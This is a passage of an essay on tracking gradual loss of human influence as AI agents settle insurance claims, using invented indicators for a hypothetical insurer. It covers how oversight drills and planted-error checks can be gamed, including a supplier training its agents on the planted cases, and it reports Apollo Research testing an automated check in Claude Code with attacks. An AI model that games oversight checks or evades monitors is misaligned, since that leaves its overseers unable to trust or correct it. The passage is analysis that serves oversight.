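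If managers cancel the rehearsal because the backlog would cost too much, the auditor should record a failure, since the managers would face the same cost in a real takeover. Rehearsals test two of the obstacles that RAND's Boudreaux expects in a true end state: lost skills and the cost of removing AI. They cannot prove that a loss is permanent, because a bigger budget or more time might still reverse it.

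### Combining the indicators

Managers often want one number that summarizes the indicators. The share of claims that staff see has fallen to 60% of its first-quarter level, the share of planted errors caught to 47%, the share of wrong refusals corrected on appeal to 94%, and staff capacity to 42%. The average of these four figures is 61%, and the lowest is 42%.

An average hides a failure whenever a gain in one ability cannot make up for the loss of another. Suppose the appeals figure had doubled to 36% while staff capacity had fallen to zero. The average would have risen to 77%, but nobody could settle a claim if the agents failed, however much appeals had improved.

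How to combine indicators depends on how the abilities they measure work together. The veto depends on the share of claims seen multiplied by the share of errors caught. That product has fallen to 28% of its starting level, which is lower than any single indicator, but appeals can correct errors that the veto missed. If the veto works as well for wrong refusals as for other errors, people correct about 21% of wrong refusals by veto or appeal in the first quarter and 18% in the last, so they keep 85% of their starting ability to correct them. Staff capacity needs a separate minimum.

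All of these percentages set the first quarter at 100%, even though people stopped only 3.6% of wrong claims that quarter. The auditor should therefore publish the original figures beside any index and judge those figures against minimums that the insurer set in advance.

### Gaming and who should measure

Goodhart's law applies to all of these indicators once bonuses or licences depend on them. Managers could schedule drills in quiet weeks, or raise the share of claims seen to 100% by telling staff to open every file for ten seconds. A supplier could train its agents or its automated check on the planted errors.

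It helps to pair each indicator with another that would get worse if someone gamed the first in the most obvious way. The share of claims seen should be reported with the share of planted errors caught, which would fall sharply if staff only glanced at files. The share of errors caught should be reported with the share of correct claims wrongly rejected, which would rise if staff rejected claims indiscriminately. Drill dates should be random within the year.

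Test cases should also stay secret from whoever is being tested. When Apollo Research tested the automated check in Claude Code, it shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the check. Apollo then tested the strengthened check on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. These results are much better evidence than a retest on the shared attacks would have been.

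Only the insurer has the logs, so it has to supply them. But both the insurer and its supplier have an interest in good results, so an outside auditor should probably write and keep the planted cases, choose the drill dates and publish the raw counts. A regulator or industry body should appoint the auditor for a fixed term, because an auditor the insurer could replace after a bad report would have a reason to be lenient. Representatives of staff and claimants should help choose the tasks and minimums, because managers may not feel the loss of the abilities that matter most to other people. The agency audits RAND has proposed would need similar safeguards.

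### Do fewer errors justify less human influence?

The insurer could argue that none of this matters because its decisions have improved. The number of wrong decisions that got past the veto fell from 482 a month in the first quarter to 297 in the eighth. The benefit to the 185 claimants a month who now avoid a wrong decision far outweighs the harm to the 15 whose errors staff would once have stopped. For small claims that are easy to reverse, this argument is right, and the insurer has little reason to make people read more files.

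It is weaker for staff capacity. If the agents were unavailable for a month, staff could settle 2,500 claims, down from 6,000 two years earlier. That would leave 3,500 more people waiting, as many as avoid a wrong decision in about 19 months. Waiting usually does less harm than a wrong refusal, so the exchange may still be worthwhile if long outages are rare. But the insurer doesn't have to make it. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. The insurer could keep the better agents and still have staff settle some claims by hand every week.

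An error count also misses losses that appear only when circumstances change. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with computer science students, those who used coding agents were productive at first but understood their code less well and so found it harder to extend. Claims staff could have the same difficulty when the insurer introduces a new kind of policy.

The measured error rate may also be wrong, because the specialists who reassess finished claims for the insurer may be losing skills too. If they came to miss 40% of errors, a true rate of 5% would look like 3%, and the apparent improvement would be false. The auditor should therefore plant errors among the specialists' cases as well. People's acceptance of the agents' work cannot replace this test. In coding sessions where agents wrote virtually all of the final code, Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65%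 of the agents' lines, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote the code together. Yet the code from the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line.

An error rate also measures decisions only against the insurer's own standard. If managers tell the agents to demand receipts for every item, a refusal for a missing receipt counts as correct, even if claimants think it is unfair. People need influence over the standard as well as protection from mistakes in applying it.

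On these invented figures, the verdict differs between groups. Staff have lost most of the little influence they had over individual claims, and the insurer should have started retraining them two quarters ago. Claimants' ability to correct a wrong refusal through an appeal was low to begin with and has not measurably changed. The table doesn't measure how far managers can still direct the agents, so the auditor needs a replay test of managers' instructions before reaching a verdict on that group.

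### Will society push back?

Extending the insurer's trends into the future assumes that nobody reacts to them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this criticism of gradual disempowerment scenarios, arguing that they assume unhindered technological progress and a largely passive public. He reads the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues as containing only feedback that makes the problem worse.

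Jedlička describes several ways society could change the outcome. People act on what they believe about a technology, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People may also organise, and the skilled professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better at this than earlier workers were. People who feel that a technology restricts their freedom may resist it. Countries with different institutions will also adopt AI at different speeds. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social upheaval that expectations of advanced AI could cause before such AI exists.

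This is a good reason not to treat a trend as a forecast, but the criticism goes too far in places. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts at correction, such as taxing AI profits, and argue that these often move the problem elsewhere. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička's own examples include English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and he notes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. He concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. Early decisions can also become hard to reverse, which would favour whichever side acts first.

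Whether society is pushing back is partly an empirical question. Counting protests or new laws would not answer it, because what matters is whether they change what organisations do:

| Data | Pushback is changing outcomes | Pushback has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Union agreements about AI | Firms with agreements leave more decisions to people than similar firms without them | Both kinds of firm delegate at the same pace |
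| Laws on human oversight | Staff catch more planted errors after the rules take effect | Governments postpone the rules, or firms add signatures that change nothing |
| Customers who leave | Companies restore a route without agents to win them back | Customers find the same agents everywhere |
| Decisions returned to people | Staff capacity rises and stays higher | Companies hand the work back to agents within months |

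The EU's postponement of its oversight duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 is weak evidence for the right-hand column. Differences between countries could provide better evidence. Suppose ten insurers sign union agreements that reserve some claims for staff, and ten similar insurers do not. Average staff capacity starts at 50% in both groups. Two years later, it is 48% at the insurers with agreements and 38% at the others. The agreements may have preserved about 10 points of capacity, unless unions were stronger at insurers that would have kept their skilled staff anyway. To check this, the auditor should compare the two groups' capacity trends before anyone signed.
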